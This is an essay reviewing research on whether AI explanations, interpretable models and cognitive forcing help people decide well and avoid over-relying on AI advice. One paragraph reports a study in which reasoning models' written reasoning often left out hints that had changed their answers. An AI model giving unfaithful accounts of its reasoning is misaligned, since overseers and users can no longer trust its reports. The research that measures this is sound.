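Many researchers have blamed these results on biased or lazy thinking. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues propose instead that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, it is reasonable to skip the check.

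Suppose the aid is wrong about 20 of every 100 lesions and a careful check catches half of those errors. If each check takes three minutes, the doctor spends 300 minutes checking all 100 lesions and catches 10 errors, which is 30 minutes per error. An explanation that cuts each check to one minute reduces that to 10 minutes per error. An explanation that doesn't shorten the check gives her no new reason to do it, however accurately it describes the model.

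Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI. In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance in a hard maze, where checking the AI's answer unaided took a lot of work. Over-reliance fell further when the explanations were easier to follow or the reward for a correct answer was larger. In the last study, the researchers used participants' choices between pay and effort to estimate how much they valued different explanations.

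In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation helps people and AI together to beat either alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. A path drawn through a maze is easy to verify. Finding out whether the maze has a way through may require trying every route, but once the AI has drawn one, the person only has to follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Many mathematical problems can likewise take enormous effort to solve, even though a proposed solution is quick to check.

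Even in a maze, checking the AI's route can confirm its answer but can't refute it. If the route crosses a wall, the AI's reasoning is wrong, but there may still be another way out. Fok and Weld also describe a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the exit with the shortest route. They predict that showing the route to the recommended exit won't help, but that showing the shortest route to each exit will. Their reasoning, which is close to Miller's objection, is that a person can't check which of several options is best by looking at only one.

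Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from published studies. In 24, they judge that the explanation did not let people verify the AI's recommendation. In 21 of those, people working with the AI did not outperform both people alone and the AI alone. In the other three they did, but they also did so without the explanation. In the remaining five tasks, the explanation did let people verify the recommendation, and people working with the AI outperformed both in all five.

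The match between verifiable explanations and successful ones is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were published. Knowing that an explanation had worked may have made them more likely to call it verifiable. They also count the sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues as a failure, but that study had no known right answers, so it could not have shown a success.

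Vasconcelos and colleagues largely agree with Fok and Weld, since an explanation that allows verification makes checking easy. They differ on what else could help. If people fail to check because it takes too much effort, more time or higher stakes should lead them to check more. But extra effort won't help if the explanation contains nothing that could show whether the recommendation is right.

Only a laboratory can verify the diagnosis of a lesion, so a heat map or list of feature contributions can't confirm it. Forecasts of reoffending are even harder to verify, because the outcome depends partly on events that haven't happened yet.

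An explanation may expose an error without proving the right answer. Fok and Weld give the example of a lung cancer model that highlights something outside the lung. They think such cases are rare, because a model can make a bad decision for a credible reason. A model can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, and a doctor who notices the flaw may then reject a correct diagnosis.

### The case where explanations raised accuracy

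The most favourable results for ordinary explanations come from an experiment on fake hotel reviews. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, used 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fakes written by crowd workers. A simple model classified reviews it had not seen as genuine or fake with 87% accuracy. In each version of the experiment, 80 participants judged 20 reviews each.

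| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The AI's recommendation | 61.9% |
| The recommendation and two similar past reviews | 69.7% |
| The recommendation and a heat map of the ten most important words | 72.5% |
| The recommendation and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Adding the heat map to the recommendation raised accuracy by more than ten points. But the AI was far better at this task than the participants, so the result has the weakness that Bansal and colleagues identified.

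Lai and Tan's figures make it possible to test whether the heat map helped people tell good advice from bad. Participants with the heat map followed the recommendation 78.7% of the time. If they had done so at random, regardless of whether the AI was right, their expected accuracy would have been

0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 0.71

Participants could decide correctly by following correct advice or by rejecting wrong advice. Their accuracy was 72.5%, only slightly higher than if they had followed the system equally often but at random. Most of their success therefore came from often following a good system, and very little came from spotting its errors.

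Lai and Tan also tried a heat map that highlighted words at random. It made people follow the recommendation more often, although less than the real one did (73.4% of the time). People also followed the AI more when they were falsely told it was only 50% accurate than when they were told nothing about its accuracy. That effect disappeared when Lai and Tan added that the AI was right "5 out of 10 times". People seem to have treated almost any extra information as a reason to trust the AI.

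Whether that is a mistake depends on how over-reliance is defined. Fok and Weld object that the usual definition judges people by the outcome of each decision, which depends partly on luck. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, deferring to the AI is sensible even in the rare case where it errs. They would instead judge people by whether they follow whichever is more likely to be right, the AI or their own judgment. By that standard, Lai and Tan's participants should have followed the AI more than they did, because they were close to guessing. But a display that gets people to follow an accurate AI only by being persuasive could also get them to follow an inaccurate one.

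### How much could an explanation add?

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed the hotel reviews and the beer and book reviews to measure how much room for improvement each task left. The measure uses an imaginary perfect reasoner who knows how often every combination of evidence goes with each outcome, updates her beliefs by the rules of probability, and always takes the action with the best expected result. Her score is the highest anyone could achieve with that evidence.

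It follows that an explanation is worthless to her. Software computes the explanation from the case and the model's output, so if she has both of those, she could have worked it out already. If R is her expected score,

R(case, output, explanation) = R(case, output)

If a person sees everything the model saw, neither the model's recommendation nor an explanation of it adds information. In that case, an explanation can help only because people fail to use all the information in front of them, so how much it can help depends on how much they miss.

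Suppose that 30 of every 100 lesions are melanomas and that the doctor only has to say whether each one is. With invented numbers, the measure works like this:

| What the perfect reasoner sees | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Only that 30 in 100 lesions are melanomas | 70 |
| The answers that doctors give with a recommendation but no heat map | 82 |
| Those answers and the heat map | 84 |
| Everything about the lesion and the patient | 90 |

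The *theoretic value* is the most that good use of the evidence could add to a blind guess, here 20 points (from 70 to 90). Doctors achieve 12 of those points, and the remaining 8 are the *human-complementary value*. The heat map directly supplies 2 of the 8. The other 6 come from evidence in the lesion and the history, so the heat map can help with those only by leading doctors to notice something they overlooked.

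The *behavioural value* is the gain measured in an experiment. If doctors get 83 right with the heat map and 82 without it, the value is one point. That gain would look like a failure if the heat map could have added 8 points, but a success if it could have added only one.

In the hotel reviews, there was a lot of room for improvement, because people who saw the recommendation without an explanation captured only about a fifth of the possible gain. Guo and colleagues estimate that the heat map raised accuracy by 10 points (95% interval 7 to 13) and the similar reviews by 8 points (4 to 11). In the beer and book reviews, the explanations contained almost nothing that people weren't already using, and their effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of one. Guo and colleagues argue that the measure would have predicted this disappointing result before anyone ran the experiment.

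The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain. No two reviews are alike, so Guo and colleagues had to group similar ones to estimate how often each kind was fake, and a different grouping could change the results.

The random heat map raised accuracy by 7 points (3 to 10), even though it contained no information about the review. The real heat map raised accuracy by about three points more, and at most that difference reflects what the highlighted words told people. The measure shows that an explanation contained useful information, but not that people learned it.

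Guo and colleagues nevertheless reject Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation must allow verification to be useful. They are right in principle, since a heat map that draws a doctor's eye to an irregular border may help her reach a better diagnosis even if she can't verify anything. But the hotel review results don't refute Fok and Weld, who are concerned with whether people and AI together can do better than either alone. People did better with the heat map than with just the recommendation, but they remained well below the AI's 87%.

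### Written reasons from a language model

The older experiments mostly tested highlights and heat maps, whereas a language model can justify its answer in confident prose. The study by Bansal and colleagues gave an early indication of how such prose might affect people, using LSAT questions. No software could write reasonable explanations for these questions at the time, so the researchers adapted explanations from a preparation book. The book had no arguments for the wrong options, so they wrote some in the same tone and at the same length. When the AI recommended a wrong option, participants who saw a polished argument for it did worse than those who saw only the AI's confidence.

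Sunnie Kim and colleagues found much the same with language-model answers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). In a preregistered experiment with 308 people, adding an explanation to an answer made participants rely on the answer more, whether it was right or wrong. Links to sources and explanations that contradicted themselves both reduced reliance on wrong answers.

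Both findings fit Fok and Weld's account, because a source or a contradiction gives the reader something to check. Fok and Weld give two examples of an AI highlighting its evidence. In the first, the question is where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that names Ulm, which is enough to confirm the answer. In the second, the question is whether a film review is positive, and the AI highlights a sentence about the wonderful special effects. The reader can't confirm the answer from that sentence, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

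A rationale can also be persuasive without being *faithful*, that is, without accurately describing how the model reached its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions, selected the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer, and checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Newer models have since replaced both, so the percentages are dated, but they show that fluent reasoning can leave out what determined the answer.

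Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, it matters less whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning than whether it lets the reader verify the answer. People often reach an answer by intuition and construct the argument afterwards, and the argument can still be sound. Their view is convincing for a maze or a question about Einstein's birthplace, because the reader can check the answer however the model arrived at it.

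This argument is less convincing for the lesion. The doctor can check the rationale's claim that the lesion is asymmetric, but she can't check whether asymmetry and a change of colour mean this patient has melanoma. If the model based its answer on a pen mark, a faithful explanation would give her a reason to discard that answer. A textbook paragraph about asymmetry would hide the error, even if every statement in it were true.

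## Does a model that people can read support their decisions?

A doctor can follow an intrinsically interpretable model's calculation from start to finish, so the model needs no second program to explain it. Experiments show that people understand simple models better when they can see the calculation. Their decisions have improved much less than their understanding, and in some experiments people who could see the calculation corrected less of the model's large mistakes.

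### Three kinds of readable model

A *points table* gives each finding a whole number of points and converts the total into a risk. Doctors have written hundreds of these tables by hand, and software can now learn them from past cases. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives a table that estimates the risk of an arrest within three years of release. It adds points for earlier arrests and for being aged 18 to 24, and subtracts one for being 40 or older. A total of 1 means a 50% risk, and a total of 4 means 95%.

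A *short decision tree* asks a few questions, and each answer determines the next question or the prediction. The simplest version is an ordered list of rules. Rudin describes one, based on Florida data, that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), very deep trees can become almost as hard to follow as a black box, a model whose workings people can't see or can't understand.

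An *additive model* gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. A doctor could look at the curve for age and see the risk rise gradually instead of jumping at a cut-off, as it would in a points table.

To keep such a model short, the software penalises length as well as errors. For a rule list, it looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

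If λ is 0.01, the software adds a rule only if that removes errors in at least 1% of the cases. The search is difficult because there are so many possible lists. Rudin's group proved theorems that let the software skip most of them, and the software found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

### A points table for melanoma

Here is an invented table for the lesion, filled in for a patient aged 55.

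| Finding | Points | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 2 | 2 |
| Recent colour change | 1 | 1 |
| Itching | 1 | 1 |
| Age over 60 | 1 | 0 |

The score is 4, and the table converts it into a risk with the formula

risk = 1/(1 + exp(4 − score))

A score of 4 means a 50% risk, close to the image model's 48%, but with the score the doctor can also work out other cases herself. If she thinks the itching comes from an insect bite, she can subtract its point, and the risk falls to 27%. That figure is right only if an itch with another cause implies the same risk as no itch. She can also see that the same lesion on a patient of 61 would score 5, or 73%. Skin doesn't change enough at that age to justify the jump, so for a patient near the cut-off she might choose a figure in between.

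The table also shows her which evidence is already included in the risk, so she can avoid counting it twice. She shouldn't raise the risk again for the asymmetry, but she can adjust it for family history, which the table leaves out. If the patient's mother had melanoma, and that doubles the odds whatever the four findings are, the odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1 and the risk from 50% to 67%.

However, the table doesn't show how the remaining 50% is divided among the other six diagnoses. Scarring and bleeding support basal cell carcinoma in Miller's prototype, but they add no points in this table. The clinic could make a separate table for each disease, but the seven risks might not add up to 100%. A single model covering all seven would fix that, but the doctor would then have seven columns of points to compare.

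Someone must also judge whether the lesion is asymmetric. Two doctors who disagree about that will get 50% and 12% for the same patient, even though both understand the table.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should build interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. She points out that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user who can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong has reason to doubt it in every case.

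An explanation can predict a model's output well while misdescribing how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial formula that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simpler formula to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that includes race can predict the scores even if COMPAS does not use it.

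Other explanations leave out too much. Rudin shows two heat maps of a photograph of a dog, one explaining why a network might label it a Siberian husky and the other why it might label it a transverse flute. The two maps look almost the same, because they show which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them.

Rudin also has practical objections to COMPAS. It ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to take into account themselves, but she suspects that many don't know this. The formula also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, the chance that a form contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

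Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would make sellers of black boxes report how accurate an interpretable model is on the same task. She accepts that a company can't easily charge for each use of a three-rule model that anyone can copy, and that building a good interpretable model takes more expertise and computing than fitting a black box to clean data.

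Most of this is about whether people can hold a model to account. It gives a court good reasons to prefer a model that a defendant's lawyer can read, but it doesn't show that a judge who reads the model will make better decisions.

### Does simplicity cost accuracy?

Rudin argues that simple models usually perform about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful recorded facts, such as age or number of arrests. Many researchers assume instead that a readable model must be less accurate. Rudin points out that a well-known graph of this trade-off, from a US defence research programme, has no units on its axes and no data behind it.

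Her evidence comes from several such problems. The three rules from Florida are about as accurate as COMPAS. In a 2018 competition to predict which borrowers would default, interpretable models did as well as black boxes. When her team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the models to find and correct faults in the data.

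Rudin also gives a theoretical reason. A limited set of past cases isn't enough to identify one best model, so many different models will fit it almost equally well. She calls these models the *Rashomon set*. The larger and more varied the Rashomon set is, the more likely it is to contain a model that people can read. This is a reason to look for one, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a given problem, and Rudin herself says only that one "probably" does.

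Photographs and recordings are a harder test for interpretable models because their raw data are thousands of numbers that mean nothing individually. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes an interpretable network for EEGs, which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Rudin is one of the senior researchers. The network sorts recordings from intensive-care patients into seizures, four other potentially harmful patterns, and everything else. It classifies each new recording by the stored examples it most resembles. It told the patterns apart significantly better than the leading black-box model.

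That result counts against a general trade-off, with two qualifications. The researchers started from the black box's trained settings, so their model is more an improvement on the black box than a competitor to it. Also, only the model's last steps are readable. A clinician can see which examples the network identified as similar but, as Barnett and colleagues acknowledge, must infer what made them similar.

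The dispute is therefore partly about how much of a model people need to be able to read. For recorded facts, Rudin makes a good case that the whole calculation can often be simple with little or no loss of accuracy. For images and signals, the EEG network kept its accuracy because most of its calculation was left unreadable. The points table for melanoma avoids this difficulty only because a doctor looks at the lesion and enters the findings.

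### Four experiments on house prices

To test whether readability itself helps, researchers have to keep the model's predictions the same and change only what people can see of the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues did this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

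Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and everyone who had a model saw the same predicted price. Some people had a model that used only two of the facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one that used all eight. Only some people in each group could see how much money the model added or subtracted for each fact, which made four versions. In the first two experiments, another group had no model.

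In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real prices. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate.

People who saw the calculation of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so it was the easiest to understand. But they followed it no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model did. They rated their confidence in it a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but the second experiment didn't reproduce that difference. Following the model more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where people with any version did better than people with no model but worse than the model alone.

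The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the calculation had the cause of the error on their screens, but their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who couldn't see the calculation.

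The later experiments looked for the reason.

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Effect of seeing the calculation on correcting large mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original version | Corrected less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Corrected less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they met the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | Corrected less without the warning; no clear difference with it |

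Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, in which people busy with the model's numbers overlook what is odd about the apartment. The third and fourth experiments fit that explanation, because something in each made people look at the apartment itself. In the first two experiments, people who saw the visible eight-feature model, which presented the most information, made the least accurate estimates of any group with a model. This also fits, although the researchers noticed it only after the fact.

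The apartment with three bathrooms was invented and has no true price, so calling the prediction a mistake relies on the researchers' judgement. That judgement is reasonable, because the model also mispriced a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the calculation estimated that apartment's actual price less accurately than people who could not. The study has more important limits, since the participants were lay people and the model was always a weighted sum. A dermatologist who has used the same points table for years may no longer find it distracting.

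Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also report two advantages of a visible model. In a pilot study, people who saw the two-feature calculation began to make initial estimates closer to the model's, before seeing its prediction, apparently because they had learned how much it added for each bathroom and square foot. The researchers also saw from the calculation that the model added a large amount for each bathroom, and they designed an apartment to exploit this weakness, which would have been harder with a black box.

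### Readability or just having help?

The EEG study is the most encouraging one with health professionals. Eight of them, none an EEG specialist, classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the AI and once without, in random order. Their average accuracy was 71% with the AI and 47% without, and all eight improved with it. They took about 32 seconds per recording with the AI and 25 without.

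The study can't show that readability produced the gain. With the AI, participants saw a similar example and a bar chart of the probabilities for each pattern. No group saw only the bar chart or worked with a black-box model, so the bar chart alone might have produced the same gain. Barnett and colleagues also chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, and five of the 13 people invited did not complete both stages.

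*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) included the missing comparison. A concept bottleneck model first uses a neural network to detect named features, such as a bird's striped chest, and then applies a simple formula to those features. Across two studies, 705 lay people sorted either emails into legitimate and fraudulent or birds into two species of sparrow. The model was right on eight of each person's ten items.

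| What participants had | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and the detected features | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and features they could change | 83% | 83% |

Showing people only the model's answer accounted for five of the seven points gained on emails and six of the ten gained on birds. The further gains from adding readable features were too small to distinguish from chance in either study.

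The features helped people with some of the model's errors. On the emails that the model got wrong, people who saw the features but couldn't change them scored 68%, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. The opposite happened with the apartments. One possible reason is that the screen listed six features as present or absent, which people could check against the email, whereas the apartment model showed them sums of money.

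### Correcting the model

People could change a feature that the model had detected wrongly, as the doctor did with the itching, and the software recalculated the answer. In the bird task, participants changed a feature 33% of the time when the model had it wrong and 5% of the time when it was right, so they mostly used the option as the designers had intended.

About a third of the participants never changed anything. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, accuracy on the birds rose to 86%, significantly higher than the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the answer. People who choose to edit may be more careful, which would produce the same pattern. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result, because excluding the non-editors made no such difference on the emails. The emails may have been harder to correct because people are more likely to disagree about whether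 a message puts them under time pressure than about whether a bird has a stripe.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the lesion example. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology examined ten photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma or a harmless growth called seborrhoeic keratosis. The model detected 22 clinical features, and the participants could adjust each one with a slider and watch its diagnosis change.

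Seven of the twelve specialists made 93 adjustments in total. Their accuracy was 78.6%, compared with 78.0% for those who adjusted nothing. The adjustments often made the list of features more accurate, but only 14 changed the model's diagnosis, and the diagnoses didn't become more accurate overall. With twelve people, the study could have missed a useful effect. It also had no unaided group, so it can't show whether the model helped the specialists.

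Correcting a feature helps only if the model gives it the right weight. This model used a small neural network to get from features to diagnosis, so the dermatologists could discover the weights only by moving sliders. With a points table, they would see at once that itching is worth one point and scarring none.

### Are the calculations the user's problem?

Miller accepts that interpretable models help people understand the decision aid, but he finds it hard to call them decision support because the person would still have to calculate the options, possibilities and trade-offs. If software helps with that, he says, the help comes from a mixture of interpretability and explanation.

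The stronger part of this objection is that the table lacks the information to answer many of the doctor's questions. She can't calculate from those four findings whether basal cell carcinoma is more likely than actinic keratosis, or whether the patient would rather have a scar than wait three months. The arithmetic is a smaller problem, because she can subtract a point for itching in a few seconds, and a program could show both risks side by side.

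Miller is right that readability is a property of a model and not in itself a kind of help, but he underrates what it makes possible. A doctor who can read the model can reject one input and keep the rest of the advice, or add a fact the model lacks. The experiments suggest that people do some of this, with modest and uneven benefits.

Rudin's Rashomon set suggests another use. If many tables are about equally accurate, a hospital can choose the one that suits its patients. A clinic for people with dementia, who may not be able to report itching, could pick a table that relies on what a doctor can see. None of the experiments above offered participants such a choice. Having several tables also carries a risk, because two with the same overall accuracy can give estimates of 50% and 27% for the same patient. A doctor who sees both learns that the data don't show which estimate is right, but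 she may also be tempted to use whichever agrees with her first judgment.

Choosing the table in advance would be safer, because the department's doctors would have time to look for faults, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with the bathrooms. In the melanoma table, they would notice that a patient of 60 or under with a symmetrical lesion can never score more than 2, or 12%. Some melanomas are symmetrical, so the doctors could change the table before it misled anyone about such a patient.

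## Does making people think before they see the answer help?

Cognitive forcing changes what people do before they see an AI's recommendation, without changing the model, the recommendation or the explanation. For example, a hospital could require a doctor to enter her own diagnosis before the software displays "melanoma". In the best-known experiment on cognitive forcing in AI interfaces, people caught more of the AI's errors when they had to wait for the recommendation, ask for it or give their own answer first, but they did no better overall. Later experiments have had mixed results, and several forcing designs had no detectable effect.

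### From checklists to interfaces

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where many diagnostic errors happen because a doctor who knows enough to avoid them settles on an answer too soon or puts the evidence together badly. Medical schools can teach doctors about the biases behind these errors, but doctors then have to remember the lesson at the bedside. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, distinguish such teaching from forcing functions, which take effect at the moment of decision. Examples include checklists and diagnostic time-outs, in which the doctor pauses to review the case before committing to a diagnosis. A hospital could also require doctors to rule out an alternative, so that one who suspects basal cell carcinoma must first write down why the lesion isn't a melanoma.

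Buçinca and colleagues cite research suggesting that forcing functions improve diagnosis more than teaching does. However, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, gave a forcing tool to a random group of doctors solving written cases that tend to provoke biased reasoning. The tool did not significantly reduce their errors.

Designers of AI interfaces have adapted the idea in several ways. They can ask people to decide before seeing the recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't become the starting point for their thinking. Ben Green and Yiling Chen found in 2019 that people made better decisions this way than when they saw the recommendation straight away. Designers can also delay the recommendation to give people time to form a hypothesis, or show it only on request, because people sometimes resist unsolicited advice that contradicts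 their first idea.

### Fast and slow thinking

These designs are based on dual-process theory, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized. It divides thinking into System 1, which is fast, automatic and based on rules of thumb, and System 2, which is slow, deliberate and tiring. People make most everyday decisions with System 1, which usually works well but leads to predictable errors.

Buçinca and colleagues think people form a general impression of how competent the AI is and apply it to every case, rather than using System 2 to examine each explanation, as designers tend to assume. An explanation can improve that impression regardless of its content. This would account for Lai and Tan's finding that people followed the AI more often when they saw a heat map of random words. If Buçinca and colleagues are right, a better explanation won't help unless something makes people examine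 it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues would describe the same behaviour as a reasonable decision to save effort. The two accounts are closer on forcing than they seem, because a person who must spend 30 seconds on a case anyway saves less by not thinking about it.

Dual-process theory predates AI that can do people's reasoning for them. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Steven Shaw of the Wharton School and his co-author have proposed adding "artificial cognition" as a third system, because people often let AI structure their thoughts and decisions. On that view, interrupting System 1 won't necessarily engage System 2, because the person may wait for the AI instead.

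Miller has a different worry, which is that designers will treat intuition as the enemy. He gives three reasons not to:

- Studies of experts at work show that intuition often leads to better or faster decisions than structured analysis. Miller cites a 2003 study of gastroenterology in which intuitive diagnosis was significantly more successful than working through hypotheses.
- Many famous biases come from experiments in which people read a description and give a single judgement. Christin Schulze and Ralph Hertwig argued in 2021 that several of these biases are less common when people can practise, gather information and get feedback.
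- The experiments in which people ignored explanations mostly tested lay people with little at stake, and experts may behave differently.

The gastroenterology result may partly reflect the difficulty of the cases. Doctors tend to recognise familiar diseases at once and analyse the cases that puzzle them, which could make analysis look worse. But Miller's general point is sound, and Buçinca and colleagues accept much of it. They describe pattern matching as an important part of expertise and recommend combining it with analysis.

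His warning also applies more to some forcing designs than to others. Making a doctor argue against her first idea forces her to work against her intuition, but making her enter a diagnosis before she sees the AI's lets her use her intuition before the recommendation can displace her hunch.

### An experiment with meals

Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing with a task that lay people could do. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten, so random guessing would get the first choice right about 10% of the time and both right about 1% of the time.

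The researchers simulated the AI to control its errors. It was correct for 75% of the meals. In the other 25%, it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and recommended replacing the second highest. On a plate of chicken, broccoli and rice, for instance, it might list only chicken and broccoli, and recommend replacing the broccoli. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could see that the rice was missing.

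The analysis covers 199 online participants. Each of them used two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. The main designs were:

- *No AI*: people saw only the photograph and the two lists of choices.
- *Explanation*: people also saw the ingredients that the AI had recognised and its four best replacements, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each.
- *Uncertainty*: people saw the same display, plus the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure.
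- *On demand*: people saw the recommendation and explanation only if they clicked a button.
- *Update*: people made their own choices, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could change their minds.
- *Wait*: people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the recommendation and explanation appeared after 30 seconds.

Buçinca and colleagues combined the explanation and uncertainty designs into a plain-explanation group, and the last three into a forcing group. These are the results for meals that the AI got wrong:

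| | Plain explanation | Forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| Got the whole decision right | 3% | 9% | 18% |
| Copied the AI's whole decision | 30% | 26% | – |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient and significantly reduced over-reliance at that step. The share who got the whole decision right rose significantly, from 3% to 9%, but the fall in over-reliance from 30% to 26% was not significant. People without AI still did much better on these meals than either group with it. Forcing recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points that people lost by seeing a wrong recommendation with a plain explanation.

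The figures for the whole decision are low partly because people had little chance of finding the best replacement by thinking harder. The researchers ranked replacements with a formula combining the reduction in carbohydrates with the share of flavour molecules the two ingredients have in common. In all three groups, only about a third of the people who found the right ingredient also chose the best replacement for it. Someone who noticed the missing rice had to replace it without help, because the AI had suggested replacements only for the broccoli. Miller makes the same objection to forcing in general, that it delays the recommendation but gives people no more help with the alternatives.

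### Why people did no better overall

Across all the meals, people got the whole decision right 35% of the time with plain explanations and 33% with forcing, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than people with no AI, who were right 17% of the time. People chose the right ingredient 56% of the time with plain explanations, 57% with forcing and 42% with no AI.

If forcing helped people catch errors, it must have cost them something elsewhere. The published averages make it possible to estimate how much. The AI was right about three quarters of the meals, so if *p* is the share of people with plain explanations who chose the right ingredient on those meals,

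0.56 = 0.75 × *p* + 0.25 × 0.08

which makes *p* 72%. The same calculation for forcing gives 67%. Forcing therefore seems to have gained 19 points on the meals that the AI got wrong and lost about five on the meals it got right. Because there were three times as many of the latter, the loss cancelled most of the gain.

The five-point loss is only an estimate from rounded averages, and Buçinca and colleagues don't report a test of it. But we would expect such a loss if cognitive forcing made people more sceptical of the AI in general, as well as better at telling when it was wrong.

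The experiment can't show which kind of forcing works best, because the three designs did not differ significantly from one another. It also can't separate the effect of forcing from the effect of attention. Jessica Hullman, writing on a statistics blog, suggests that researchers use any improvement from interrupting people as a baseline for more elaborate designs, since it indicates how much attention alone can achieve. Without that baseline, they might credit a new kind of explanation with a gain that came from making people stop and look.

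Researchers sometimes test explanations with what Buçinca and colleagues call a proxy task, in which participants see an explanation and predict what the AI will answer. This is a strong form of cognitive forcing because it makes participants study the explanation. An explanation that does well in such a test may do worse in a clinic, where the doctor is thinking about the patient.

### Who benefits, and who minds?

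*Need for cognition* is a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. High scorers tend to seek out more information and process it more deeply, while low scorers rely more on surface cues, such as whether a source is famous. Buçinca and colleagues worried that cognitive forcing might mainly help people who already like to think, so they gave participants a four-question version of the measure and split them at the median score.

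These are the results for meals that the AI got wrong:

| | High scorers, plain explanation | High scorers, forcing | Low scorers, plain explanation | Low scorers, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Got the whole decision right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that cognitive forcing helped high scorers more, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Forcing significantly helped both groups find the right ingredient, by 21 points for high scorers and 17 for low scorers. For the whole decision, the gain was significant only for high scorers. That difference in significance doesn't establish that the groups differ, which would take a direct test of the difference between their gains. The researchers don't report one.

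High scorers also followed the AI's errors more often than low scorers when they saw plain explanations (77% compared with 50%). Low scorers found the right ingredient about as rarely as high scorers, so this difference doesn't show that they were better at catching errors. They more often chose an ingredient that was neither correct nor the AI's suggestion.

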